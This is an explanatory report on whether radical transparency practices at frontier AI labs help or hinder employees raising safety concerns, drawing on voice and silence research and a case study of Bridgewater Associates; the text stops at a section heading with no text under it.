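# Radical transparency and safety dissent inside AI labs

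## What radical transparency and safety dissent mean

Radical transparency is a management policy of making nearly all information, discussion and criticism inside a company visible to all its staff. Safety dissent is an employee's objection, on safety grounds, to something the company is doing or plans to do. This report covers both at frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The question is whether radical transparency makes employees of these companies more or less likely to raise a safety concern early with someone inside who could act on it.

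The answer matters because employees usually know about a model's risks before the public does. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that employees "see AI's risks first". A frontier AI company trains and tests a model before the public can use it. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described arguments over whether to release such models and whether to train new ones. Few outsiders could have started those arguments, because few had seen the models work.

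### What can happen to a concern

Suppose an engineer at a lab believes that the safety tests on a new model were too short. Telling the head of testing would be voice, which means raising a concern or suggestion with someone inside the organisation who could act on it. Silence means knowingly withholding a concern one could have raised, and exit means leaving the organisation because of such a concern. Sending the test schedule to a reporter would be a leak, which means passing confidential information to outsiders without permission.

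Whistleblowing overlaps with both voice and leaking. It means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, either through an internal channel, such as the company's compliance office, or an external one, such as a regulator. The law protects only some of these reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol may not break any law. The 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in 2024 faced the same problem. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower law covers reports of law-breaking, and the risks that worried the signatories were still legal.

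The economist Albert Hirschman gave exit and voice their technical sense in the 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Hirschman asked how firms, organisations and states recover from decline. Customers or members who notice the decline can leave (exit) or complain (voice), and a complaint gives detail that a departure does not. For Hirschman, loyalty is an attachment that makes people reluctant to leave. It gives voice time to work, since a loyal member stays and argues when an indifferent one would already have left. Loyal members need not be obedient, and may well complain the loudest. Hirschman also saw a danger in easy exit, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and their complaints would have been the most effective.

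In a 1974 follow-up to his book, reprinted as *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), Hirschman offered an explanation for why people stay silent. Everyone benefits from a better public policy, whoever fought for it, so each person has a reason to stay quiet. People who seem apathetic often do care, but have "the expectation that someone else will exert himself". In a lab where three hundred people can read the same worrying test result, each of them can expect someone else to raise it.

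The essay is more hopeful about voice than this suggests. Hirschman argued that fighting for a public cause can feel like a reward in itself, which reduces or removes the usual burden of speaking up. Customers quietly abandon an ugly car, but "safety problems will bring out voice". Voice also has an advantage when producers do not yet know how to make a product well, because they need the information in complaints. Frontier AI fits that description because, according to Mills, researchers have found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models.

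It is less clear how far this applies to employees. Hirschman was writing mainly about customers, citizens and shareholders, who do not draw a salary from the organisation they criticise. Exit can also be expensive for lab staff, however attached they are to the lab. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, though the company later backed down. Money on that scale keeps people in their jobs much as loyalty does, but it gives them no reason to speak up while they are there and may well discourage them from doing so.

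A survey by Movchan Agency points the same way. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% named fear of an industry blacklist and 40% named fear of losing equity or vesting. The 82% is weak evidence on safety dissent at frontier companies because it covers AI workers at large, mixes safety concerns with doubts about accuracy, and counts anyone who has ever held back, including people who spoke up on every other occasion. The reasons people gave are probably more useful.

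One person can also take several of these routes. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a widely read post on 9 September 2026, citing the risk that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). Fortune (2026) reported that he called on other employees to follow his lead. He combined exit with public speech, and this need not have involved a leak, since a person can explain a resignation without revealing anything confidential. A count of resignations or leaks is therefore a poor measure of how much voice came before them.

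### Four practices under one name

Washington State University's *What Is Radical Transparency?* describes the usual practices, which let employees read the company's sales figures, the minutes of executives' private meetings, and their colleagues' salaries and performance reviews. The page traces the idea to the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, whose founder, Ray Dalio, wanted "independent thinkers who are going to disagree". It is marketing for a business degree, but its lists of benefits and drawbacks are useful. Everyone knows what the company's problems are, but people who know that everyone can judge their work become self-conscious and reluctant to try anything new. Both effects can occur in the same company, because seeing its problems is different from being watched by colleagues.

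For someone with a safety concern, the bundle consists of four practices. The example of the engineer and the short tests can illustrate all of them.

**Open access** means that staff can see documents, results and discussions from outside their own team. The engineer, who works on a chat product, opens the testing team's results for the next model and notices that the tests ran for only three days. The opposite policy, compartmentalisation, limits information to the people whom managers judge to need it for their work. Open access lets more people see information that could worry them or that they could leak. It also lets them check a concern before they voice it, which may settle some concerns immediately.

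**Exposure of speech** means that the company records what an employee says, or shows it to a wide audience, under the employee's name. The lab films its launch meeting and posts the video, so every colleague, including the engineer's next manager, can watch the engineer object that three days is not enough. Embarrassment can deter employees from speaking up, and so can legal risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that if outside assessors find that a company knew of a possible harm and failed to respond properly, the finding may help to establish negligence in court, and it lists such legal exposure among the reasons staff may censor themselves. A filmed meeting could create the same worry. Still, a record can help the dissenter, since nobody can later deny having heard the warning.

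Washington State University relays a suggestion that companies ease into radical transparency by opening an anonymous message board, answering every post in a positive tone, and removing the anonymity after a few weeks. According to the university's page, employees will then be "completely honest" in public. This assumes that people will write the same things under their own names as they did anonymously, which needs evidence.

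**Open rating of individuals** means that colleagues score one another's work, judgement or character, and everyone can see the scores. After the launch meeting, the others present give the engineer four out of ten for judgement, and the score appears on a profile the whole company can read. The effect on dissent depends on what the raters reward. Colleagues who value caution might give the engineer a higher score for objecting.

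**Open reasons** means that decision-makers tell staff what they decided, on what evidence, and how they answered objections. The head of the lab posts a note explaining that the model will launch on Tuesday, which results settled the matter, and why three days of testing was enough. The engineer may accept the answer, come back with better evidence, or conclude that the company will never listen and leave.

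Company policies often mix these practices or adopt part of one. In a safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI committed to documenting its internal safety group's decisions and reasoning. It also let employees request a summary of test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Letting employees request summaries is a limited form of open access. Documenting the reasoning perhaps goes halfway to open reasons, because staff may not be told what was written down.

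Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addresses the company every two weeks, speaking for an hour from a three- or four-page document, and answers employees' questions in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, likened this to Dalio's radical transparency. The two practices are only partly alike, and a lab could adopt either without the other. Dalio's method has employees openly criticise one another and their seniors, while Amodei's account is mostly about what the chief executive tells the staff.

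Management scholars also use "transparency" to mean different things. In *Making Transparency Transparent*, Bernstein (2017) reviewed research on observation at work and found at least four meanings: monitoring, where people see one another's activity; process visibility, where they watch a workflow; surveillance, where managers watch closely and constantly; and disclosure, where someone reveals secret information. His categories do not exactly match the practices above, and he was interested in effects on performance rather than dissent. Open access and open reasons are mostly disclosure, while exposure of speech counts as monitoring or surveillance, depending on whether colleagues or managers are watching.

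Bernstein's main complaint was that management research has nearly always taken the side of the person watching and neglected how people behave when they feel watched. This matters for dissent because people may hide more when others try harder to observe them. A manager who records every meeting could know less about the staff's worries than one who records none, if the staff have stopped voicing them.

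A lab could show its staff every test result, keep their conversations private and let them report concerns anonymously. Another could film every meeting, publish everyone's ratings and keep the executives' reasons for decisions secret. Both might call themselves radically transparent, but an engineer with a safety concern would face nearly opposite conditions in them. The effect of radical transparency on safety dissent therefore depends on which practice is meant.

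The same practice may also work differently from team to team, partly because teams differ in psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks such as admitting errors or disagreeing. Researchers measure it by questionnaire. *Safety First* (2026), following Amy Edmondson's 1999 framework, had employees rate their agreement with statements such as "I feel safe offering new ideas" on a seven-point scale.

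### Openness to staff and openness to the public

In AI policy, "transparency" often refers instead to what a company tells customers, regulators and the public about its models. A company can be open with its employees and guarded in public. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Amodei as saying that he tries to be "unfiltered" with employees but that public statements often require "defensive communication". In her 2002 Reith Lectures, Onora O'Neill gave a reason to expect this difference, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen develops in *Transparency is Surveillance*. People who must let outsiders evaluate their choices may retreat into evasive, uninformative statements. One of O'Neill's examples is employers who write bland references.

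Leaks connect radical transparency and safety dissent. Candour inside a company depends on trusting colleagues not to leak what is said, and Amodei ties his frankness to hiring people the company trusts. A company that fears leaks may respond by restricting access to documents or monitoring its staff. *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection of cases by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, includes a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, email and documents, including messages meant for only a few colleagues. The team used it to work out which employees had seen information that later appeared in the press.

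### What the evidence covers

No study has measured the effect of any of the four practices on dissent in AI labs. Much of the research on the labs concerns their written policies. The survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) included sixteen questions for companies about whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *AI labs’ internal channels* compared the published reporting channels of seven frontier labs and found that they varied widely in scope, protection against retaliation and the independence of whoever reviews a report. Such research establishes what a company promises, but not whether the engineer with the short tests would use the channel.

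Case histories come closer to showing how people behave, but they have a serious selection bias. In AIWI's collection, all six named insiders tried internal channels before going outside, while the sixteen anonymous cases reached the public through journalists. AIWI drew on public sources, so its collection is very unlikely to include concerns that a manager quickly resolved. This makes it weak evidence that internal channels fail. Some of the six named insiders worked at companies such as Facebook and Tesla, on matters far from frontier models.

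With Coventry University, AIWI has also designed an anonymous survey of staff at six frontier AI companies, and it plans to publish a report. The survey asks what stops people from speaking up and how their employers evaluate concerns. The answers could fill a gap, although people who respond to a whistleblowers' organisation may not be typical of their colleagues. AIWI has said it will not compare companies, so the survey can't show whether staff raise more concerns at open labs than at closed ones. A direct test would have to count the concerns staff raised before and after a lab changed one practice, for instance by no longer filming its launch meetings.

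Until someone does that, the evidence on cause and effect has to come from other workplaces, experiments, and industries with longer experience of safety reporting. Findings about how people talk in front of an audience probably apply best to labs, since labs hold meetings too. Findings about formal protection are harder to apply, because a lab employee may be objecting to a danger that breaks no rule and has not yet happened. The colleagues who hear the objection may also gain from the launch. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites experiments in which groups behaved dishonestly when they shared a reward, and suggests that a rise in a frontier company's market value could act as such a reward.

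## How an employee decides whether to speak up

Before an engineer objects that three days of testing was too short, they have to notice the problem, decide it is worth raising, weigh the personal risk, estimate the chance that someone will act, and choose whom to tell. The process can stop at any of these steps. Management researchers have studied most of them for decades, though in hospitals, factories and offices rather than AI labs.

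### Noticing a problem and judging it worth raising

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, opened a 1996 paper on drug errors with the case of an evening nurse who checked a heart-surgery patient and found a bag of lidocaine hanging where a bag of heparin should have been. The patient had arrived more than 24 hours earlier, and at least six professionals had shared responsibility for the patient by then, according to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. Edmondson considered failing to notice an error as critical as making one.

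Office workers often notice problems and keep quiet. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 part-time MBA students who worked full-time in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four (85%) had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. Twenty-six of those 34 indicated that colleagues knew about the same issue and felt just as uncomfortable raising it. A man at a non-profit told the interviewers, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything".

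Whether employees speak up also depends on the kind of problem. Some interviewees could discuss their own tasks and projects with a boss but not how the organisation was run. About a third had withheld a problem or suggestion about the organisation's processes or performance, and 22.5% had withheld a disagreement with a policy or decision. An engineer on a chat product who objects to another team's testing schedule is both raising a problem with a process and disagreeing with a decision.

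People also follow unspoken rules about what counts as a proper concern. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, ran four studies of such rules, which people absorb without examining them and which tell them when it is unsafe or improper to raise something at work. They drew the rules from interviews at a large corporation, where people held back even suggestions meant to help the company, and then used a survey to check how widely the rules applied. *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blogger's summary of the paper, lists five:

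- The boss will probably identify with whatever you criticise.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- Don't bypass the boss.
- Don't embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up has bad consequences for your career.

The rule about solid data is a particular problem for safety dissent because concerns about a harm that has not happened yet rarely come with such data. The engineer can show that the tests ran for three days but not what ten days would have found. A person who obeys the rule may wait until after the launch, when the data exist but the concern is much less useful.

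### Weighing the personal risk

The risks that interviewees described to Milliken and colleagues were largely social. One consultant worried less about promotion than about becoming "an outcast in the family". Twelve of the 40 interviewees feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and eleven feared damaging a relationship. Nine feared retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion, and eight worried about upsetting someone else or getting them into trouble. People could give several reasons, so these groups overlap. The researchers inferred from the interviews that a label can lead colleagues to trust the person less and stop cooperating, which makes the job harder to do well and eventually hurts the person's career.

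Even if a lab promised never to fire dissenters, most of what discourages employees from speaking up could remain. For example, colleagues may stop inviting a dissenting engineer to meetings without anyone telling them to.

How risky speaking up seems depends heavily on the team, as Edmondson found in the 1996 hospital study. She expected better-led units to have fewer drug errors, but they had more detected errors. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals, using daily chart reviews, ward visits and confidential written reports. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists returned a survey about their units. The detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Psych Safety gives their correlation with staff ratings of the nurse manager's coaching as .74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of the units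 matched perfectly.

Well-led units may have recorded more errors because they made more mistakes or because staff hid fewer of them. Several findings favour the second explanation. Coaching had a correlation of .79 with errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, but its correlation with errors that also turned up in the charts was .31, which was not statistically significant. If the well-led units had been more careless, more errors should have turned up in their charts too. Leadership also had no link with the rate of drug reactions that involved no mistake, which staff have little reason to hide. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit.

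Still, eight units is a tiny sample, and the correlation of .55 between the survey's direct measure of willingness to report and detected errors was not significant. Edmondson also conceded that the data could not separate the errors people made from the errors somebody detected. Similarly, if staff raised twice as many concerns after a lab stopped filming its launch meetings, the lab could not tell from the count alone whether it had become more candid or more dangerous.

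Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse from a punitive unit who felt treated "like a two-year-old who had been bad" after making a mistake. In the more open units, nurse managers discussed their own mistakes with staff. Edmondson told the magazine that the effect belonged to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, rather than to the culture of a whole organisation, and that units within one hospital differed. This is a problem for company-wide policies meant to change dissent, because an engineer's own manager may matter more than the chief executive's promises.

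Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, called this climate psychological safety and designed a questionnaire to measure it. She surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office-furniture manufacturer. Psychological safety had a correlation of .80 with members' own reports of "learning behavior", which includes asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors. Its correlation with ratings of the same behaviour by managers outside each team was .60.

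The lower figure is probably the better guide, because people who like their team tend to rate everything about it highly. The questions also partly overlap. The psychological safety scale includes an item on whether members can "bring up problems and tough issues", and the learning scale includes one on whether they speak up to test assumptions. Edmondson's factor analysis, a statistical check on which answers cluster together, separated the two scales cleanly, but they still seem closely related for the purpose of studying voice.

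It is also unclear whether feeling safe leads people to speak up or speaking up leads them to feel safe. Edmondson surveyed the teams only once and acknowledged that the design could not show causation. She suspected a loop, in which someone takes a risk, the team does not punish it, and everyone feels safer the next time. Taking measurements at different times helps a little. Infection Control Today's *Patient safety improves when leaders walk safety talk* describes a survey of 54 Belgian nursing teams on whether head nurses' actions matched their words on safety, with a follow-up on error reporting six months later. The later reports cannot have influenced the earlier answers, but a team that was already candid may have stayed candid.

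At the furniture company, teams with more support from the organisation also felt safer (a correlation of .70). This is relevant to open access because the support scale covered whether the team was "kept in the dark about current developments and future plans". But it also covered training, expert help and whether good work was rewarded, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of information.

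*Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 136 samples that cover more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. For individuals, after statistical corrections, psychological safety correlated at .62 with learning behaviours and .52 with information sharing. Its correlation with voice, or speaking up, was only .31, based on eight samples and 4,758 people. Squaring .31 gives about .10, so psychological safety is associated with roughly a tenth of the variation in voice. That is useful, but most of the difference between people who speak up and people who don't is related to other factors.

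Even .31 may be too high. When the same people rated both their leader and their psychological safety, the correlation was .45, but it was .29 when the ratings came from different people. The correlation with task performance was .40 on subjective measures and .07 on objective ones. Frazier and colleagues also found stronger results in published studies than in unpublished ones. For citizenship behaviours, the category of helpful extra effort in which they placed voice, the correlation was .35 in published studies and .26 in unpublished ones. *Psychological safety scientific summary*, a 2024 review by CIPD, a professional body for human resources staff, searched peer-reviewed journals and had 350 studies left after its first screening. Relying on journals improves quality control but may introduce the same upward bias.

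A team can make it safe to speak up and still be strict about the work. Edmondson defined psychological safety as confidence that the team will not embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up, and she distinguished this from "a careless sense of permissiveness". Her distinction addresses some managers' worry that too much psychological safety lowers standards, because people who expect no punishment may stop taking care. Lower standards would be a serious problem in a lab, where the engineer needs the testing team to be careful as well as approachable.

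A definition can't show that real teams manage to be both psychologically safe and high-performing. Edmondson had some evidence that they do, since outside managers gave higher performance ratings to the teams that felt safer (a correlation of .47). Frazier's correlation with objective performance was only .07, which makes optimism based on such ratings hard to justify, though it gives no sign that safety harms performance. Hannes Leroy, who led the Belgian research, told Infection Control Today that hospitals need "both prioritizing existing safety protocols and constructive responses to errors", and he treated the two as somewhat in conflict. A manager can easily discipline one employee for skipping a test and thank another for reporting it, but this is harder when the same employee did both.

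### Weighing the chance of being heard

An employee who feels safe may still see no point in speaking up. Of the 40 people Milliken and colleagues interviewed, ten gave futility as a reason for silence, with remarks such as "why bother". Twelve cited fear of being labeled, eleven fear of damaging a relationship, and nine fear of retaliation. The sample is small, and only one person separates each reason from the next.

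The furniture-company study allows a rough statistical comparison of fear and futility as reasons for silence. Alongside psychological safety, Edmondson measured team efficacy, the members' confidence that the team could do its job. She reasoned that people would reveal an error if they expected no rejection and thought the team could use the information. When she considered efficacy alone, it predicted learning behaviour. Once she added psychological safety to the analysis, efficacy no longer predicted the members' own reports of learning, though it was still linked, less strongly, to the outside managers' ratings. Fear seems to matter more, but team efficacy doesn't fully capture futility, because an engineer may be sure that the team can run longer tests and equally sure that the head of the lab will refuse to pay for them.

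Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. They concluded that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. This finding is hard to attribute to futility or fear alone, because powerless people have reason to expect that others will ignore them and also have less protection if someone takes offence.

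Employees who stay silent often expect both that speaking up will change nothing and that it will hurt them. A woman in financial services, who had heard how her boss answered a colleague's complaint, told Milliken and colleagues, "I knew that I wouldn't get anywhere and would only lose out". She would not have spoken up if her boss had become kinder but no more willing to act, and perhaps not if he had become more willing to act but stayed vindictive.

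On balance, fear appears to be a more common cause of silence than a sense of futility, if fear includes worry about a bad reputation among colleagues. The data do not show that fear of formal punishment is more common than futility. The balance could differ in AI. AI workers in the Movchan Agency survey named blacklisting and lost equity each nearly twice as often as Milliken's interviewees mentioned retaliation of any kind. The researchers asked different questions of different people, so the gap is only suggestive, but high pay and a small number of employers could plausibly explain it.

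Fear and futility need different remedies. Hiding the engineer's name reduces fear but doesn't help if management ignores reports. Evidence that managers changed course after an earlier concern makes speaking up seem less futile, though it may not reassure someone whose manager holds grudges. A sense of futility may also be more closely linked to quitting than fear is. A woman at an internet consultancy told the interviewers that everybody had known about a problem there, and added, "A lot of people quit. They didn't think it would make a difference."

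### Choosing a listener

The unspoken rules limit where and to whom the engineer can speak up. "Don't bypass the boss" excludes the head of the lab, and "don't embarrass the boss" excludes the launch meeting if the engineer's manager is there with senior colleagues. That leaves a private conversation with the manager, who may have approved the three-day schedule. Another of the rules is to assume that a manager who did so will probably take criticism of it personally.

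Many people stay silent out of loyalty as well as caution. A woman in financial services who liked her boss told Milliken and colleagues that if she went above him, "He'll feel like I am snitching on him." Eight of the 40 people interviewed blamed their silence partly on a poor relationship with their supervisor, the only person the rules allow them to tell.

Milliken and colleagues suggested giving employees a route outside the hierarchy, such as an ombudsman who would keep names confidential on sensitive issues so that nobody could label or retaliate against the person who spoke up. Such a channel changes both the risk of speaking up and the chance of being heard, but it may not change them equally.

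### A worked example

A simple formula combines the two. Let p be the chance of being heard, meaning that someone acts on the concern, and B the benefit if they do. Let r be the chance of retaliation and C its cost. The value of speaking is then

p × B − r × C

and silence counts as zero. All the numbers below are invented. The engineer sets B at 10 and C at 20, so retaliation would hurt twice as much as success would help.

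| How the engineer speaks | p | r | p × B | r × C | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privately, to the manager | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| In a meeting visible to all staff | 0.35 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Through a trusted confidential channel | 0.40 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 | +3 |

The visible meeting slightly improves the chance of being heard, because managers find it harder to ignore an objection that everyone has heard. It also doubles the chance of retaliation, which makes silence the better choice. With the chance of retaliation (r) at 0.20, the chance of being heard (p) would have to exceed 0.40 for speaking to be worthwhile. Whether an audience really changes the odds this way is a question for experiments on public and private speech.

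The confidential channel is worth 2 more than the private conversation, and half of the gain comes from each side of the formula. This gain depends on the channel being trusted. If reports went to an inbox that nobody with authority read, p might fall to 0.05 and the value to −0.5, however well the channel protected names.

Suppose the engineer holds a large amount of unvested equity, so that C is 40. The private conversation is now worth −1 and the visible meeting −4.5, while the confidential channel is still worth +2. Or suppose that C is 20 again, but three hundred colleagues have read the same test results, and the engineer thinks there is an even chance that one of them will get the tests extended even if the engineer says nothing. Speaking then adds half the benefit it did before, and the value of the private conversation falls from +1 to −0.5. This is Hirschman's free-rider problem,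 and it suggests that open access could make some of the people it informs less likely to speak up.

Milliken and colleagues compared the decision to stay silent with this kind of calculation, but warned that it leaves out emotion. Frightened people more easily remember things that confirm their fear, so they may overestimate the danger. If the real chance of retaliation in a private conversation is 0.10 but it feels like 0.20, the engineer values the conversation at −1 and says nothing.

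Employees may not calculate at all when deciding whether to speak up. *A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate* points out that established remedies for silence assume employees deliberately weigh the risks and effectiveness of speaking, and argues that implicit beliefs shared within teams also need attention. Detert and Edmondson found that reluctance does not always feel like intense fear. In a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, they wrote that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". An engineer who feels this way may never compare the likely results of speaking up and staying silent.

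Several of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed had learned to keep quiet by seeing or hearing how bosses treated colleagues who spoke up. If employees at AI labs learn the same way, a lab that makes speaking up safer may see little change until its staff have watched someone try. In most companies, only a few people witness such an exchange. A lab that films its meetings would show everyone how the first dissenter was treated, whether well or badly.

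## Bridgewater: recording meetings and rating staff

Ray Dalio's hedge fund, Bridgewater Associates, is the best-known example of a company where everyone could watch how a dissenter fared. By 2017 its roughly 1,500 employees managed about $160 billion. Staff could replay most meetings and had a duty to voice their criticisms, which should have made silence rare, but insiders disagree about whether it did.

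### Tapes, dots and weighted votes

Bridgewater recorded most meetings and kept the recordings in a "Transparency Library". The library eventually held tens of thousands of hours of audio and video, according to *The horror of working at the world's biggest hedge fund* (Australian Financial Review, 2023), an extract from reporter Rob Copeland's critical book *The Fund*.

Employees also carried iPads and scored colleagues about 15 times a week on some 75 attributes, such as "Willing to Touch the Nerve", according to FA Magazine's *In Dalio's Quest To Outlive Himself, Principles To Become Law*. By 2017 they had entered about 3 million of these scores, called dots, or about 2,000 per employee. Software turned the dots into a personal profile called a baseball card, and anyone could look at anyone else's.

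Bridgewater also used the ratings to estimate each person's "believability", or how far others could trust that person's views, and gave believable people more weight in votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people at an AI lab vote on whether to extend the three-day tests. Seven engineers with a weight of 1 each want longer tests, and three executives with a weight of 3 each want to launch. The executives win 9 to 7. If one of the engineers had a weight of 5 because of a record of finding serious faults, the engineers would win 11 to 9. Weighting can help an expert dissenter, but only if the company has a record to judge by. A lab can't score its staff on catastrophes that have not happened, whereas a fund eventually learns whether an investment made money.

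Staff reported business problems in a public "issue log" and a quarterly survey. They could also raise sensitive matters privately, through an anonymous complaint line or a confidential employee relations team, Dalio wrote in a reply to The New York Times reproduced in Shen (2016), *Read the World Largest Hedge Fund's Response to Claims of Harassment*.

Bridgewater based these practices on a rule it still lists among its principles: "no one has the right to hold a critical opinion without speaking up". The firm also banned talking about people behind their backs, and Business Insider reported that doing so three times meant dismissal. One former employee told Fortune (2024) that the ban was hugely helpful. When she got a full-time offer, her manager sent her the recording of colleagues discussing her.

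The ban could also discourage dissent. People often discuss a worry with a trusted colleague before they raise it with a boss. If the engineer thinks the head of testing made a poor decision, even discussing it privately with a teammate might break the rule. The engineer would have to go straight to the head of testing or say nothing.

### Dalio's case for making dissent a duty

Dalio traces his method to a wrong prediction. In 1982 Mexico defaulted on its debt, as he had expected, but the depression he also predicted never came. He lost so much money that he let almost all his staff go and borrowed $4,000 from his father. Dalio said in his TED talk *How to Build a Company Where the Best Ideas Win* that he then began asking himself "How do I know I'm right?" and looking for smart people who would disagree with him.

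Dalio argues that everyone holds some wrong opinions and that other people are often better placed to notice the errors. They can do so only if they see the evidence and hear the reasoning themselves, so the firm records its meetings. Someone who notices an error and keeps quiet leaves colleagues to act on it, so he considers speaking up a duty. He also believes that "bad things happen behind closed doors", and that recordings protect staff from other people's spin.

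Much of this argument supports open access and open reasons, which a lab can provide without broadcasting the engineer's objection. Dalio says he publishes criticism as well because staff need to see that it is allowed, particularly when he is the target. This is a serious argument for making criticism public, since people learn to keep quiet by watching how bosses treat others.

The duty changes the engineer's calculation. In the earlier example, objecting in a meeting visible to all staff was worth −0.5 and silence was worth zero. If the lab had a one-in-ten chance of discovering the engineer's silence and imposed a penalty of 10, silence would be worth −1, and speaking would be the better choice. However, a company can rarely detect an unvoiced opinion. It is most likely to find out after something has gone wrong, too late for the warning to help.

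Dalio's favourite illustration is an email in which an employee, Jim Haskel, told him he deserved a "D-" for his performance in a meeting and had plainly not prepared. According to ERE, a recruiting news site, Dalio apologised, copied in the management committee and asked it to check whether this was part of a pattern. He let the whole company read the email. In the same talk, he described a 24-year-old researcher, just out of college, who rated him three out of ten for balancing open-mindedness and assertiveness.

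Both stories show that junior people sometimes criticised Dalio openly, and that he was pleased to advertise it. But he chose the examples, and each concerns his conduct in a single meeting. A boss gives up little by admitting that he was disorganised once. An engineer who wants to delay a launch is asking executives to give up much more, because they have already committed to the date and stand to make money from it.

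Dalio also credits the culture with the firm's investment success. Bridgewater's main fund gained 44.8% in 2010 and 25.3% in 2011, then averaged about 2.5% a year from 2012 to mid-2017. Dalio and his principles were there throughout, so the culture can't explain the difference. Returns depend on markets and trading models, so they are poor evidence of whether staff speak up.

### The favourable account

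*An Everyone Culture*, by the adult-development researchers Robert Kegan and Lisa Lahey and their colleagues, makes the best academic case for Bridgewater. It argues that most people in ordinary organisations do a second, unpaid job of hiding their weaknesses and managing what others think of them, and that a company gets that effort back if it treats weaknesses as normal and helps people work on them.

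If this is right, an engineer who doesn't need to look competent all the time could raise a half-formed safety worry without waiting for the solid data that unspoken rules require. Still, admitting one's own weakness is different from telling the company that its plan is dangerous, and Kegan and colleagues are mainly interested in personal growth.

Their method also limits what the book can establish. Kegan spent time at Bridgewater and listened to more than 100 hours of meetings, far more than most commentators have, but a recording contains only what people were willing to say while it was running. Kegan and Lahey also chose companies that seemed to be succeeding. In an article reposted by the blog Shyam's Slide Share Presentations (2014), they explained that they had asked their contacts for organisations committed to developing everyone, found about 20, and picked two that stood out and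 were willing to be studied. This is a sensible way to learn how such a company operates, but it provides little evidence of how often the approach fails. Kegan likened Dalio's principles to constitutional democracy, good in theory though "the reality can be different".

### Who joined and who stayed

Many recruits left quickly. According to FA Magazine's *Behind The Bridgewater Shakeup*, Dalio said that 21% left in their first year and another 10% in their second, with the rate falling to 3% by the fifth. Chief Investment Officer's *Dalio*, a report on his appearance at a Milken Institute conference, puts first-year departures higher, at a third of new hires.

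High turnover can have causes other than fear of dissent. Some recruits may have left because they hated being criticized, and others because their own criticism was ignored. The second group would worry a safety-minded lab much more, but the turnover figures don't distinguish between the two groups.

Bridgewater also hired unusual people. Royle (2026), in *Bridgewater Associates ex-recruitment boss reveals the secret 'unpopularity' interview test*, reports that a former head of recruitment used the unpopularity test on hundreds of candidates and would reject anyone who had never walked away from a safe, cushy job. Those who joined and lasted through two years of ratings were probably far more comfortable with conflict than ordinary office workers. A lab that began filming and rating its existing researchers would get a different result, and perhaps many resignations.

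Hiring the same kind of people would shrink a lab's already limited pool of experts. Bridgewater had trouble recruiting engineers to its culture and its Connecticut headquarters, which slowed work on its technology. Jon Rubinstein, a former Apple executive who joined as co-chief executive, lasted ten months.

Burton (2023), in *A prior office romance disrupted the first year on the job*, attributes long tenures at Bridgewater to cultural fit, good pay, and non-compete clauses that became stricter as executives rose. In 2023, Bridgewater pointed out that a third of its more than 1,200 employees had been there for at least a decade. This was some evidence that they could tolerate the culture, but much weaker evidence that they felt free to object, since the pay and the contracts would have kept many of them anyway.

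The firm's own surveys have a similar problem. In 2016 staff gave an average of 4.4 out of 5 to the statement that Bridgewater's culture and principles were key to its success, but a frightened employee could sincerely agree with that. In a 2017 survey, 99.4% of respondents said that communication was open and honest and that their manager genuinely cared for them. This result is hard to interpret because unhappy staff may have already left, or may have been careful about what they told the firm. It would be more useful if an outside researcher asked staff anonymously about concerns they had kept to themselves.

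### The Tarui complaint and the labour board

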